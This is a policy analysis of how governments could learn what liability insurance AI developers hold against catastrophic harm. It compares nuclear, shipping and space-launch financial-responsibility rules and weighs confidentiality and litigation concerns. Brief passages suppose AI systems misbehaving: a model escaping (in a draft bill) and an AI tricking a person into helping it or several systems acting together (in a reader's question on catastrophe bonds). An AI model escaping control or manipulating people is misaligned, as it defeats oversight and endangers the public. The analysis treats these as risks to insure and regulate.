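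A derivative pays when an agreed price or index reaches a set level, or when an agreed event occurs, whether or not the holder has lost anything. But under New York law, an insurance contract pays when a chance event harms the policyholder's interests. Since 2010, federal law has barred states from regulating swaps, a common kind of derivative, as insurance. Vermont lets captives take on or pass on risk through parametric contracts, which typically pay according to a measurement rather than the actual loss.

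If a developer only earmarks cash for claims, as OpenAI considered doing, all its creditors can compete for that cash in a bankruptcy. A properly drafted trust for victims would protect it better.

| Contract | Authority most likely to see it | What the authority could find |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity or guarantee | SEC, if a public company gave it | The most the company could pay, or why it can't estimate that |
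| Liability cap | None routinely | Standard terms are often online, but negotiated ones are private |
| Bank credit line or letter of credit | Federal Reserve and other bank supervisors | The borrower's name and the amount |
| Swap | Commodity Futures Trading Commission | The parties, amount and terms |
| Cash set aside | SEC, if the developer is public | The amount, if its use is legally restricted |

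The largest US banks regularly send the Federal Reserve details of individual corporate loans and commitments of $1 million or more, so bank supervisors have a list of exposures by borrower. Insurance supervisors have no such list for AI developers. Parties to a swap must also report it to a central database. If someone sold a developer a swap on AI losses, a federal official could probably find it more easily than an ordinary liability policy.

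Guarantees are easier to trace than uninsured risks because of the accounting standard ASC 460. It requires companies to disclose the most they could pay under many guarantees and indemnities, even if they are very unlikely to pay, or to explain why they can't estimate the amount. A public company that had guaranteed $1 billion of a developer's liabilities would generally have to disclose the guarantee if the sum was material to its investors.

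### What developers are known to have

Microsoft certainly had a captive in 2018, but it is not publicly known whether it covers AI liability. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no cap. A government couldn't calculate the maximum liability under these indemnities even if it had every contract. Anthropic also has contract terms that protect it, but it warns in its share-offering documents that these may be insufficient, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

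Sellers also reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement, which suggests that insurers paid some of it.

Other companies support Anthropic's spending on computing with much larger sums. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic, and that the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic had $15 billion left on a credit facility from Amazon in July 2026. Neither should count as cover for a catastrophe, because Broadcom's guarantee protects lenders, not victims of an accident, and Anthropic can draw on Amazon's facility only as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

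Capefearadvisors pieced together the chip deal from four other companies' filings, without one from Anthropic. If a public company had guaranteed a developer's liability for accidents, a similar search of its filings might reveal the guarantee.

OpenAI had considered a captive but had not set one up when The Stack reported on it, and the developers' mutual is only a proposal. There is no publicly known case of an investor guaranteeing a developer's liability for a catastrophe, or of a derivative on that liability. Private deals could exist, but a developer could give a government a copy of any contract it had signed.

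## Making developers prove their cover

A developer has copies of its insurance policies, its captive insurer's contracts and the indemnities it has signed, so a government could ask it for all of them instead of tracing each through a different regulator. Governments usually do this through a financial responsibility rule, a law that makes an operator prove it can pay for harm before it may operate. US agencies apply such rules to nuclear plants, ships and commercial rockets.

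### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large power reactor must have two layers of cover for harm to the public. Federal regulations set the amounts. The first layer is $500 million of insurance for each site. The second is a promise by the owners of all large reactors to share any accident costs above the first layer, up to about $158 million per reactor.

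According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, 95 reactors take part, so in millions of dollars the two layers come to

500 + 95 × 158 ≈ 15,500.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the same total, $15.5 billion. The NRC's figure of more than $16 billion appears to include a 5% surcharge that owners may have to pay if claims exceed both layers.

The second layer pays slowly because no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year for one accident. If the $5 billion disaster in the example were a nuclear accident, the second layer would owe $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor, which would take owners two annual payments.

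The owner proves the first layer by filing a copy of its policy and the insurers' certificate that the copy is true and the policy is in force. If the insurers have already filed their standard wording with the NRC, the owner need only file the page of names and amounts. The NRC can also demand proof that the insurers have "clear ability to meet their obligations".

The second layer is only a promise, so each owner has to show every year that it could pay. As proof, it can offer a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan agreement, government securities in escrow, or accounts showing that it could find the cash within three months. If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property. An industry pool for AI accidents would need similar checks.

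Nuclear cover is also easy to trace because one pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the liability insurance. Other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, according to the NRC, so there should be almost no silent cover to look for. Most AI exposure, by contrast, is probably in policies that don't mention AI.

### Ships

A ship of more than 300 gross tons generally needs a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard to use US waters. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's volume.) The Code of Federal Regulations' *33 CFR Part 138* sets the amount by formula, adding a sum for oil spills to a sum for other hazardous substances. A double-hulled tanker of 100,000 gross tons needs

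100,000 × ($2,500 + $300) = $280 million.

A container ship of the same size needs $160 million, because its rate for oil is $1,300 a ton.

A formula lets a company work out how much cover it needs without negotiating. For oil tankers, the formula can use the ship's size, which limits how much oil it can spill. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be a developer's revenue or the computing power it used in training, but neither puts a comparable limit on the harm a model can do.

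The Coast Guard relies on a form in which up to four guarantors promise to pay, rather than on the shipowner's ordinary policy. Each year it reviews the finances of any insurers acting as guarantors. The guarantors can split the amount by percentage but not into layers. The developer's tower in the example would break this rule because its captive pays first and the ten insurers pay only once that money is gone. With a single layer, officials don't have to work out whether a cheap settlement in a lower layer would release the insurers above it.

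Victims can claim directly against a guarantor, which has few defences. For instance, it can refuse to pay because the shipowner caused the spill through wilful misconduct, but not because the owner misled it when applying for cover. Limiting the defences removes most of the uncertainty about policy wording, but it also deters some insurers. After Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the mutual clubs that insure most large ships refused to sign the guarantees, and specialist companies provided them instead.

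The Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship that has no certificate, and the government can seize it. A regulator would find it harder to detain an AI model, but it could require developers to prove they have cover before they release one.

### Space launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount of cover required for each launch it licenses, based on its estimate of the "maximum probable loss". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility* rules define this as the largest loss reasonably expected, which for harm to the public includes losses with a probability as low as one in ten million. The FAA can't require more than $500 million of cover for harm to the public, or more than the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. It can require up to another $100 million for damage to government property.

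The government may pay up to $1.5 billion (in 1989 dollars) for claims above the required amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). SpaceNews reported that the annual defence bill extended this arrangement through September 2028.

The FAA's method works for rockets because engineers can model where debris might fall and how many people live there. Nobody could make a credible one-in-ten-million estimate for an AI model, so an AI regulator would probably have to choose a round number, as in the nuclear rules.

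At least 30 days before a launch, the company normally sends the FAA a certificate signed by its insurers that lists the policy's exclusions. The company includes its broker's written opinion that the insurance meets the rules. It keeps the policies and must show them to the FAA on request. The broker's opinion would be especially useful for AI, because the Federal Insurance Office can't compel brokers to report.

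The rules also control the policy's terms. The insurer has to pay even if the launch company has broken the policy's conditions, stopped paying premiums or gone bankrupt. The insurer must pay from the first dollar, unless the company has put its deductible in escrow or shown that it has money available to pay claims. Under the same rule, the developer in the example would have to set aside $100 million in cash for its retention.

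### Cancellation, self-insurance and publicity

| | Nuclear plants | Ships | Launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| If cover is ending | The owner proves renewal or replacement at least 30 days before | The guarantor gives 30 days' notice | The company gives 30 days' notice and needs FAA approval |
| Self-insurance | Allowed, with three years of audited accounts | Allowed, if the company has enough net assets in the US | Allowed, if it protects victims as well as insurance would |
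| What the public can see | The required amounts and the standard policy wording | The ship, its operator, its tonnage and the certificate's expiry date | The required amount, if the FAA publishes the licence |

The FAA's rule on changes is the best model for AI. It applies to any change that reduces the limit or the extent of the cover, so a launch company couldn't quietly accept a new exclusion halfway through a policy. A rule that applied only to cancellation wouldn't apply if an insurer added an AI exclusion to a developer's policy but left the limit at $700 million.

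The shipping rules have the most precise test for self-insurance. A company must have working capital and net worth at least equal to the required amount, counting only assets in the United States but subtracting liabilities anywhere in the world. It must report within five days if it falls below the threshold. Anthropic might well pass such a test for a $1 billion requirement without buying any insurance, given the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it reported for June 2026. Most of its commitments to cloud providers would not be subtracted, because accountants generally don't record a future purchase as a liability until the supplier delivers.

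None of these rules requires an operator to prove cover beyond the minimum. Mutual clubs typically insure tankers for up to $1 billion of oil pollution, but the certificate for the 100,000-ton tanker is for only $280 million. If Congress made AI developers prove $500 million of cover, the developer in the example could use part of its tower as proof and never disclose the rest.

### AI laws and bills

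California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do not require developers of general-purpose models to hold liability insurance or to report any coverage they have.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but doesn't require a developer to show that it could pay for one. The attorney general can demand documents when investigating a suspected breach, but this power would be a poor basis for requesting a developer's tower of insurance policies, because being uninsured doesn't breach the law.

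New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. It assigns oversight to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's insurers. If New York required developers to report their cover, the department would receive the reports and could question many of the insurers named in them.

The EU's AI Act requires the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems to have insurance, but doesn't require it of developers. The European Commission can demand the information it needs to assess whether developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. But the Act doesn't require developers to be able to pay for harm, so the Commission would struggle to justify asking about their insurance.

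Self-driving cars are an exception to this pattern. California requires companies that test them on public roads to show $5 million in coverage through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. SpaceX has to prove to the FAA that it can pay if a rocket injures bystanders, but no comparable rule applies to harm caused by its Grok models.

Published summaries of the main federal proposals of 2026 don't mention insurance either. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework focuses on standards, testing and incident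 reports (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill. The bill would let a judge block a model that could soon cause deaths or damage on roughly the scale that SB 53 calls a catastrophe, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists safety plans and outside evaluation among the developer's duties, but not proof that the developer could pay for that damage.

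In Senate talks in September, negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This is the widest information power under discussion. A secretary might argue that a reasonable company insures itself, but a developer could reply that insurance pays for harm and doesn't prevent it. Congress would therefore do better to mention insurance explicitly.

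Other proposals concern liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Greater liability gives developers a reason to buy more insurance, but governments still wouldn't know what cover developers had bought. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on company liability, so a proof-of-cover requirement could soon be added to one of them by amendment.

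Federal law might override the rule of a state that acted first. Trahan's office told Saxena that an earlier draft of the House package would have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. A state could reduce that risk by putting the duty to prove cover in its insurance code, since Congress has long left insurance regulation to the states.

### Proposals for compulsory cover

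Trout based his 2024 proposal on the nuclear system. Developers of the most advanced models would be solely liable for catastrophic accidents, whether or not they were at fault. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure up to the cap. He doubted that a cap far above $200 billion would make them any more careful.

Making only the developer liable would help a government see who pays. Victims couldn't sue the developer's customers over the same accident, so the customers' liability insurers would have much less to pay. In the example, the $1 billion that one insurer owed through 1,000 customers' policies would largely disappear, and more of the loss would fall on the developer's insurance tower, which officials could inspect.

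Trout (2025) favours a "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate over a "broad, shallow and permissive" one. The narrow mandate would cover only catastrophic risks at a few major developers, ideally through one specialised mutual. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also argues for a mutual, which he expects to enforce standards and review members' incidents. Dattani co-founded the company Trout works for, which sells AI insurance.

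Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could instead require developers to issue a minimum amount of catastrophe bonds as a condition of their licence. Investors would want to know what they were covering, so developers would have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits. The requirement could therefore produce public information as well as money. One reader replied that Reti and Weil had said too little about what would trigger a payout, and asked whether a bond would pay if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, or if systems from several developers acted together.

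### Too little cover to buy

The most immediate objection is that developers couldn't buy the cover. If Congress required $1 billion per developer, each would need twenty insurers offering the $50 million limits now available for AI. Reti and Weil's first bonds would supply only $70–100 million per developer. A strict mandate could then effectively ban any developer not rich enough to insure itself.

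A regulator could avoid this by copying the launch rules, which never require more cover than the market offers at a reasonable cost. It could start by requiring $100 million and raise the amount as insurers gained experience. Supporters also expect a mandate to attract new insurers. The specialist guarantors that appeared after the Oil Pollution Act are some evidence for this, although the ships they guarantee were generally already insured by the mutual clubs.

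The nuclear record gives less reason to expect insurance cover to grow. Insurers had $140 million of cover available for the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to the NRC, and they offer $500 million per site today. That is a decrease after inflation, because $140 million in 1979 was worth more than $600 million in today's money. Nearly all of today's $15.5 billion in total cover comes from the reactor owners' promises to one another. AI has far fewer large developers, so ten of them would each have to promise $1.5 billion to create a $15 billion pool.

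### A minimum that becomes a ceiling

Critics of compulsory insurance also worry that companies will buy only the legal minimum. Insurers might design their products around that minimum, and politicians might treat it as enough.

In the nuclear industry, the supply of insurance probably determines the required amount rather than the reverse, because the Price-Anderson Act ties the requirement to what private insurers make available. The NRC requires $500 million, which is also the most that American Nuclear Insurers will sell for one site. For ships, the required amount is deliberately set equal to the legal limit on the owner's liability, though an owner whose conduct was bad enough loses that limit.

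To keep the required minimum from becoming a ceiling, lawmakers can leave developers liable for everything above it, so that a company with assets to protect still has a reason to buy more cover. This conflicts with Trout's proposal, in which the liability cap helps to make the risk insurable. Lawmakers could also raise the minimum automatically, as the Coast Guard does for inflation, or require developers to report all their layers of cover, not just the compulsory part.

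### The burden on smaller developers

At the example's invented price of 2% of the limit, $1 billion of cover would cost $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Catastrophe bonds at Reti and Weil's estimated price would cost the same company $100–140 million, or 20–28% of its revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue couldn't afford either kind of cover.

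Trout replies that a few companies would dominate the industry anyway, and that a mandate lowers premiums by spreading the risk across every developer instead of only those who choose to insure. But the first point doesn't help a small company that hopes to compete, and spreading the risk does little to lower premiums when only a handful of developers share the cost.

Lawmakers could exempt small companies or ask less of them. The nuclear rules do this for small reactors, which mostly need between $4.5 million and $74 million in cover, depending on their power and how many people live nearby. Under the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, the duties would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

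But startups are also the companies least likely to be able to pay for a disaster, so a revenue-based exemption would leave out some of the developers for which insurance matters most. A requirement based on what a model can do would be better targeted, though harder to write and enforce.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, raises a more basic objection to paying for harm afterwards. It argues that no fund can compensate people for an existential catastrophe, so only regulation in advance will work. Trout doesn't propose insurance as a substitute for regulation, and the article itself calls for "financial backstops" alongside licensing and safety tests. Insurance is more relevant to a disaster like the $5 billion grid failure, after which there would still be courts to award compensation and victims to receive it.

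### Reporting without a mandate

A government that wants information could require each large developer to report the cover it has, even if it has none, without making it buy any. Developers could comply despite the shortage of insurance, and reporting would cost little because the documents already exist.

The developer could file:

- every liability policy, with its endorsements, retention and remaining limit;
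- its captive's policies and reinsurance, and any promise to repay a reinsurer;
- large indemnities and guarantees that it has given or received;
- letters in which an insurer has warned that it may not pay a claim.

Existing rules offer ways to check the file. Insurers could certify that the copies are true, as they do for nuclear plants, and the broker could give an opinion on whether the list is complete. The law could require the developer to report any reduction in cover 30 days in advance. People who make false statements about a ship's cover can be prosecuted, and a new law could do the same for developers.

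Reports of developers' cover would help lawmakers decide whether to mandate a minimum and how high to set it. A $500 million minimum would change little if five developers each reported $1 billion of cover, but would require a tenfold increase if they each reported $50 million. Reporting alone wouldn't make more money available to victims, and a developer with no insurance could comply by reporting that it had none.

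A government could start even sooner with the AI services it buys. Public contracts often require suppliers to show certificates of insurance, so a contract for an AI service could also require the supplier to disclose its liability cover. This wouldn't reach developers that sell nothing to the government.

### What the developer's files would answer

Suppose the developer in the example filed everything on the list.

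| Question | What the file would show | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on risk? | The developer, its captive, the captive's offshore reinsurer and the ten insurers | The ten insurers' reinsurers |
| For how much? | The $100 million retention and the $200 million and $700 million layers | How much the ten insurers keep |
| Does the wording respond? | The full text, including negotiated exclusions | How a court would read it |
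| Can the payer pay? | The captive's reinsurance and, with accounts, the developer's own finances | The finances of the outside companies |
| Which other policies would the event strike? | At most, names of customers in the contracts filed | Those customers' insurance |

The file would include several contracts that are otherwise hard to find. One is a policy bought directly from a foreign insurer, for which the only other record might be a tax return. Another is the developer's promise to repay its captive's reinsurer, which Vermont's regulators might never see. The file would also include silent cover in the developer's own policies, since the developer would have to file its general liability policy whether or not the policy mentioned AI.

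The biggest gap is in reinsurance. Outside companies bear $850 million of the $5 billion loss, and about half of that, $420 million, reaches them through reinsurance that the ten insurers bought. The developer isn't a party to those contracts and seldom knows who signed them. A law could make the developer ask its insurers about them, but if a reinsurance treaty covers a whole class of business, the insurers might not be able to say how much of it would be available for one customer.

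The insurers' names would still help state regulators, who could ask these ten for their reinsurance contracts instead of sending a data call to hundreds of companies. They could then ask supervisors abroad about specific reinsurers. Regulators would have to do this soon after each renewal, because the insurers in a tower can change every year.

The developer's file would be least useful for assessing accumulation. A developer knows which businesses pay for its models but not how they are insured, and it may not know who uses a model through another company's software. It could give regulators a list of customers that run power grids, hospitals or banks. The regulators would then have to ask those customers, or their insurers, which policies a failure of the model would trigger.

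## Confidentiality and the case against wider disclosure

Officials who obtained the developer's policies or its insurers' reinsurance contracts could rarely publish them, and could share them with other officials only under certain conditions. Insurers and developers rely on these limits and have some good arguments against loosening them.

### Where one policy could go

Suppose a state examiner asks one of the ten insurers for the $70 million policy it sold to the developer. In a state that follows NAIC's *Model Law on Examinations* (1999), the policy becomes part of the examination's working papers. The public can't get it through an open-records request. Private plaintiffs can't subpoena the commissioner's copy or use it as evidence, and the commissioner can't testify about it in their lawsuits. The commissioner can still use the policy in a regulatory or legal action, and can publish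 it for that purpose.

Plaintiffs who sue the developer in federal court can still get the developer's own copy, so the secrecy matters more for papers they couldn't easily find elsewhere, such as the insurer's estimate of its worst loss. The finished examination report is less protected because the commissioner may publish it after a waiting period, though it would rarely describe a single policy. States differ on this, and Alabama's commissioner can withhold a report for as long as they think necessary, according to NAIC's *Financial Examinations Standards for Insurers* (2024).

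Answers to a data call may be less protected from disclosure. NCOIL's *Market Conduct Model* (2025), a model law from an association of state legislators, advises states to protect these answers explicitly. A state that wants candid answers about AI would do well to check whether its own statute protects them before sending the questions.

The commissioner could next send the policy to the Federal Insurance Office (FIO). Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the policy would keep any privilege it already had but gain no new one, and the state's confidentiality rules would still apply. If the insurer sent the same policy straight to FIO, it would lack the protection of a state examination, so insurers have a reason to send it through the state first.

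The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to whatever insurers submit to FIO, but it exempts confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers at least information that a business customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A negotiated insurance policy should qualify. Another exemption, for reports used in supervising financial institutions, less clearly applies because FIO doesn't supervise anyone.

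FIO might then want to show the policy to a federal body that tests AI models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Title 31 expressly preserves privilege when FIO shares data with state insurance regulators, but doesn't mention sharing with other federal agencies. The *Insurance Data Protection Act*, the Senate version of the bill to end FIO's subpoena power, would also preserve privilege when FIO shares data with those agencies, making it safer for FIO to pass on what it has.

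British law is stricter. If the insurer were a Lloyd's syndicate and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had the policy, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 would generally forbid the PRA to disclose it without the consent of both the syndicate that supplied it and the developer it concerns. Anyone who received the policy from the PRA would be under the same restriction, and breaking it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A freedom-of-information request would also fail, because British law exempts information that another statute forbids a public body to disclose.

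Regulations provide exceptions to confidentiality, known as gateways, mainly for listed bodies with particular functions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but isn't a regulator, probably couldn't receive the policy for its own purposes. But the PRA could probably show it to the institute to get help with the PRA's own work, such as writing an AI disaster scenario for insurers.

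### Sharing with an AI safety authority

In the United States, an insurance commissioner who wants to give the policy to an AI authority has to determine whether that authority counts as a "regulatory agency" and can keep the policy confidential. Section 1215.8 of the California Insurance Code, which covers confidential filings by insurance groups, allows sharing with regulatory agencies and law enforcement if the recipient agrees in writing to protect the documents. Under SB 53, the state's AI law, developers' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is not obviously a regulatory agency.

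A promise of secrecy offers little protection if the recipient's public-records law would force it to release the policy. The NAIC's model law assumes that the recipient has the legal authority to protect documents but, according to a drafting note, doesn't provide for checking this. The New York State Senate's *Cooperation with other regulatory agencies* (2023), a section of the state's insurance law, requires the recipient to verify its authority in writing.

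New York has an easier route. The staff of its new AI office, DIGIT, answer to the same superintendent as the state's insurance examiners, so showing them the policy might not count as sharing it with another agency. The attorney general also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. That unit could probably receive the policy as a law enforcement authority.

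DIGIT could also ask the developer directly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the registration statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and developers must renew it every two years or when there is a material change. DIGIT can also consider new reporting rules that would help safety and transparency. These powers look broad enough for New York to try asking about insurance, though a developer might object that its insurance has little to do with safety or transparency.

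The weak point would then be keeping the insurance policy secret. The RAISE Act exempts reports of safety incidents and certain risk assessments from New York's public-records law, but it doesn't mention insurance policies, so the developer would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and sensitive commercial information. For example, when the bond insurer FGIC gave the state's insurance department the terms of a $200 million settlement, it asked for confidentiality under the insurance law and separately for an exemption from the public-records law, according to a decision published by New York Courts.

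A workable agreement between the two authorities would identify the law that lets the AI authority refuse public requests for the policy, name the staff who may read it, and bar them from passing it on without the commissioner's consent. It would also require the AI authority to claim the privilege if someone subpoenaed the policy. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. The same platform might carry insurance documents, though each state would still need the legal power to keep them confidential.

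The AI authority might learn more from the developer's insurance application than from the policy. The authority could compare what the developer told its insurers about its models with what it told the government. A serious misstatement in the application could also give an insurer grounds to cancel the policy, so the $70 million might not be available after a disaster.

### Whether visible cover attracts lawsuits

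Lawyers who are paid only if they win prefer defendants who can pay. Disclosing a billion-dollar insurance tower could therefore attract weak claims as well as strong ones, and might encourage plaintiffs to hold out for more money. The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts that visible insurance would draw suits away from small businesses that use AI and towards the companies that develop the models. It acknowledges that this could also help victims get compensation.

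The best evidence comes from directors' and officers' insurance. New York requires companies incorporated there to disclose their premiums for it, but most other states don't. *The cost of disclosure regulation* (Donelson, Hopkins and Yust, 2018) treats this difference as a natural experiment, using private insurance data on companies inside and outside New York.

*The Cost of Disclosure Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) examines securities class actions from 1998 to 2010, which shareholders typically file after a share price falls. Among New York companies, higher premiums were followed by more lawsuits, and the increase came entirely from cases that courts dismissed. The relatively few cases that survived produced higher settlements. The paper estimates that nationwide disclosure would have added weak cases equal to about 12–19% of all securities class actions. In a year with 200 class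 actions, that would mean 24 to 38 more, each with legal bills for a company that had probably done nothing wrong.

Disclosing premiums could attract suits because a high premium suggests both that the company has a high limit and that its insurer thought it was likely to be sued. Publishing only a developer's limits would remove much of the second signal, but we can't tell from the study how much of the effect would remain. The higher settlements are also hard to interpret because plaintiffs in any federal case can see the defendant's policy soon after suing. New York's rule therefore probably affected which companies lawyers chose to sue more than what they knew when they settled.

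Companies choose where to incorporate, so those in New York may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't fully control for. A court can also dismiss a case that has some merit. Still, the board that sets US accounting standards proposed broader disclosure of possible legal losses in 2008 and 2010, then dropped the project after companies and lawyers objected that it would trigger litigation.

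A Canadian study is weaker evidence about disclosure. Gillan and Panasian (2015), in *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance*, found that companies with this insurance were more likely to be sued, and more so the more cover they had. But this pattern could arise even if no plaintiff ever saw a policy, because managers who expect trouble may buy more insurance, or insured managers may take more risks.

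None of this shows that publishing a developer's insurance tower would lead to more suits after a catastrophe. When share prices fall, lawyers can choose among many companies to sue, but if one AI model caused a grid failure, its developer would be an obvious defendant. Anthropic's published cash holdings are far larger than a billion-dollar tower, so lawyers would have reason to sue it even if they knew nothing about its insurance. Disclosure could more plausibly lead to more everyday claims, and to more suits against a startup whose insurance is worth more than its other assets.

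Reporting only to regulators avoids most of the problem, since plaintiffs choosing whom to sue wouldn't see the figures. But voters, customers and researchers couldn't check whether the regulators had noticed a gap or acted on it.

Publishing policy limits after a delay is a partial alternative that works better for some types of policy than others. "Claims-made" insurance generally covers claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so last year's limit is of little use to a new plaintiff. "Occurrence" insurance covers injuries that happened during the policy period, even if the victim sues years later. A government would have to wait much longer to publish those limits, and by then they would not help in setting a backstop.

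### Trade secrets and the cost of reporting

An insurer that has spent years learning to price AI risk would not want competitors to see its prices, its questions to customers or the exclusions it has negotiated. If rivals could copy these for free, fewer companies would pay to develop them. AI developers also have secrets to protect, because their insurance applications may describe weaknesses in their models. In a market with only a few insurers, publishing prices could even raise premiums by letting each insurer see what the others charge.

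A government can answer most of its questions without publishing any of this. Regulators could publish limits and standard exclusions while keeping applications, prices and negotiated wording confidential. But whether an insurer pays often depends on the wording. If a confidential clause excluded infrastructure failures, outsiders who saw only the $700 million limit might be badly misled.

Reporting costs are a more ordinary problem, and they are hardest on small insurers. If an AI return cost $50,000 a year to prepare, that would be under 4% of the $1.4 million that each of the ten insurers collects on the example's policy, but 10% of the income of a new insurer with $500,000 in premiums. Silent cover would cost more to report because someone would have to read the policies. Some insurers might exclude AI rather than report on it.

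Governments usually deal with this by exempting small companies. FIO can set a minimum size below which insurers don't have to answer its compulsory requests. The terrorism data call has a similar exemption, though the U.S. Department of the Treasury doesn't extend it to captives or foreign surplus lines insurers. The Treasury also gets workers' compensation data from rating bureaus so that insurers don't have to supply it.

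A premium threshold would work badly for AI. If regulators exempted every insurer with less than $10 million in AI premiums, all ten insurers in the example could qualify, and the entire $700 million layer would go unreported. A threshold of $25 million in total AI limits would include all ten but still exempt a small insurer with twenty $1 million policies. This threshold would miss little of a developer's tower, but it could miss substantial accumulated exposure if hundreds of small insurers each stayed just below it.

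### Estimates that could end up in court

Insurers have a particular reason to dislike questions about silent cover. Suppose an insurer tells its regulator that it might owe $1 billion on the 1,000 policies it sold to the developer's customers. If those customers later claimed, their lawyers would want to use that estimate in court as evidence that the insurer itself had read the wording as covering AI. An insurer that foresaw this could report zero, leaving the regulator worse informed than if it had never asked.

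The NAIC's model law keeps examination papers out of private lawsuits and has each state's courts respect similar privileges from other states. The protection may not cover every email the insurer's staff wrote while preparing the estimate. It can also hurt policyholders, because an insurer could tell its regulator that a policy probably covers AI, tell the customer that it doesn't, and rely on the privilege to hide the contradiction.

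A regulator can reduce the danger by asking each insurer only for the combined limits of all its policies without an AI exclusion. Nobody could sensibly quote that total as the insurer's opinion of what its wording covers. The regulator would get a reliable maximum for what insurers could have to pay, but would not learn how much they expect to pay.

### Publishing the gaps

A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might avoid one that reported only $50 million of cover, even if that supplier had the safer model. Investors might avoid it too. The first developer to publish its cover would suffer for a shortage of insurance that affects the whole industry, and a startup might lose the customers whose payments would have helped it buy more. An insurer that published a large silent exposure could face similar trouble with its shareholders.

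Customers and investors are often right to worry about an uninsured loss. A hospital could use information about a developer's coverage to negotiate a higher liability cap or a guarantee from the developer's parent company. Anthropic has already warned investors that its insurance may not be enough, so publishing its coverage limits would add detail to a risk it has admitted. If every developer had to report on the same day, none would have to be the first to disclose. Delaying publication would soften the reaction further, but a hospital signing a contract today needs to know about this year's policy.

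### When a total gives away a name

Publishing only market totals answers several of these objections in home insurance, where hundreds of companies contribute to each figure. There are only a handful of advanced AI developers, so a total can reveal nearly as much as a list of the individual figures.

Suppose five developers have these limits (all invented):

| Developer | Limit ($m) |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 |
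| B | 300 |
| C | 100 |
| D | 50 |
| E | 50 |
| Published total | 1,500 |

B knows its own limit, so it can subtract $300 million and conclude that A has at most $1.2 billion. That is only 20% above the true figure. Statistical agencies often guard against this by publishing a total only if

total − largest − second largest ≥ p% of the largest,

where the agency chooses p. Here the left side is $200 million, or 20% of A's limit. An agency that set p at 25 would have to withhold the total.

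Comparing totals from two years can reveal more. If a sixth developer joined and the total rose to $1.9 billion, anyone could guess that the newcomer had about $400 million, provided the others had renewed at the same limits. New York will publish a list of the large developers that register with DIGIT, so the newcomer's name would be easy to find.

Officials could hide the developers' coverage by combining it with that of the 1,000 customers, whose policies have limits totaling $5 billion. The published total would be $6.5 billion, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of it protected developers. Officials could instead publish ranges, such as "one developer has more than $500 million". That would show whether large towers exist, but the public couldn't use it to judge whether $1 billion was a sensible starting point for a backstop.

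In Britain the choice may not be entirely up to officials. Section 348 lets the PRA publish a summary of confidential information only if nobody can use it to learn anything about a particular person or company. A total for five developers might well fail that test if one of them held two-thirds of the cover.
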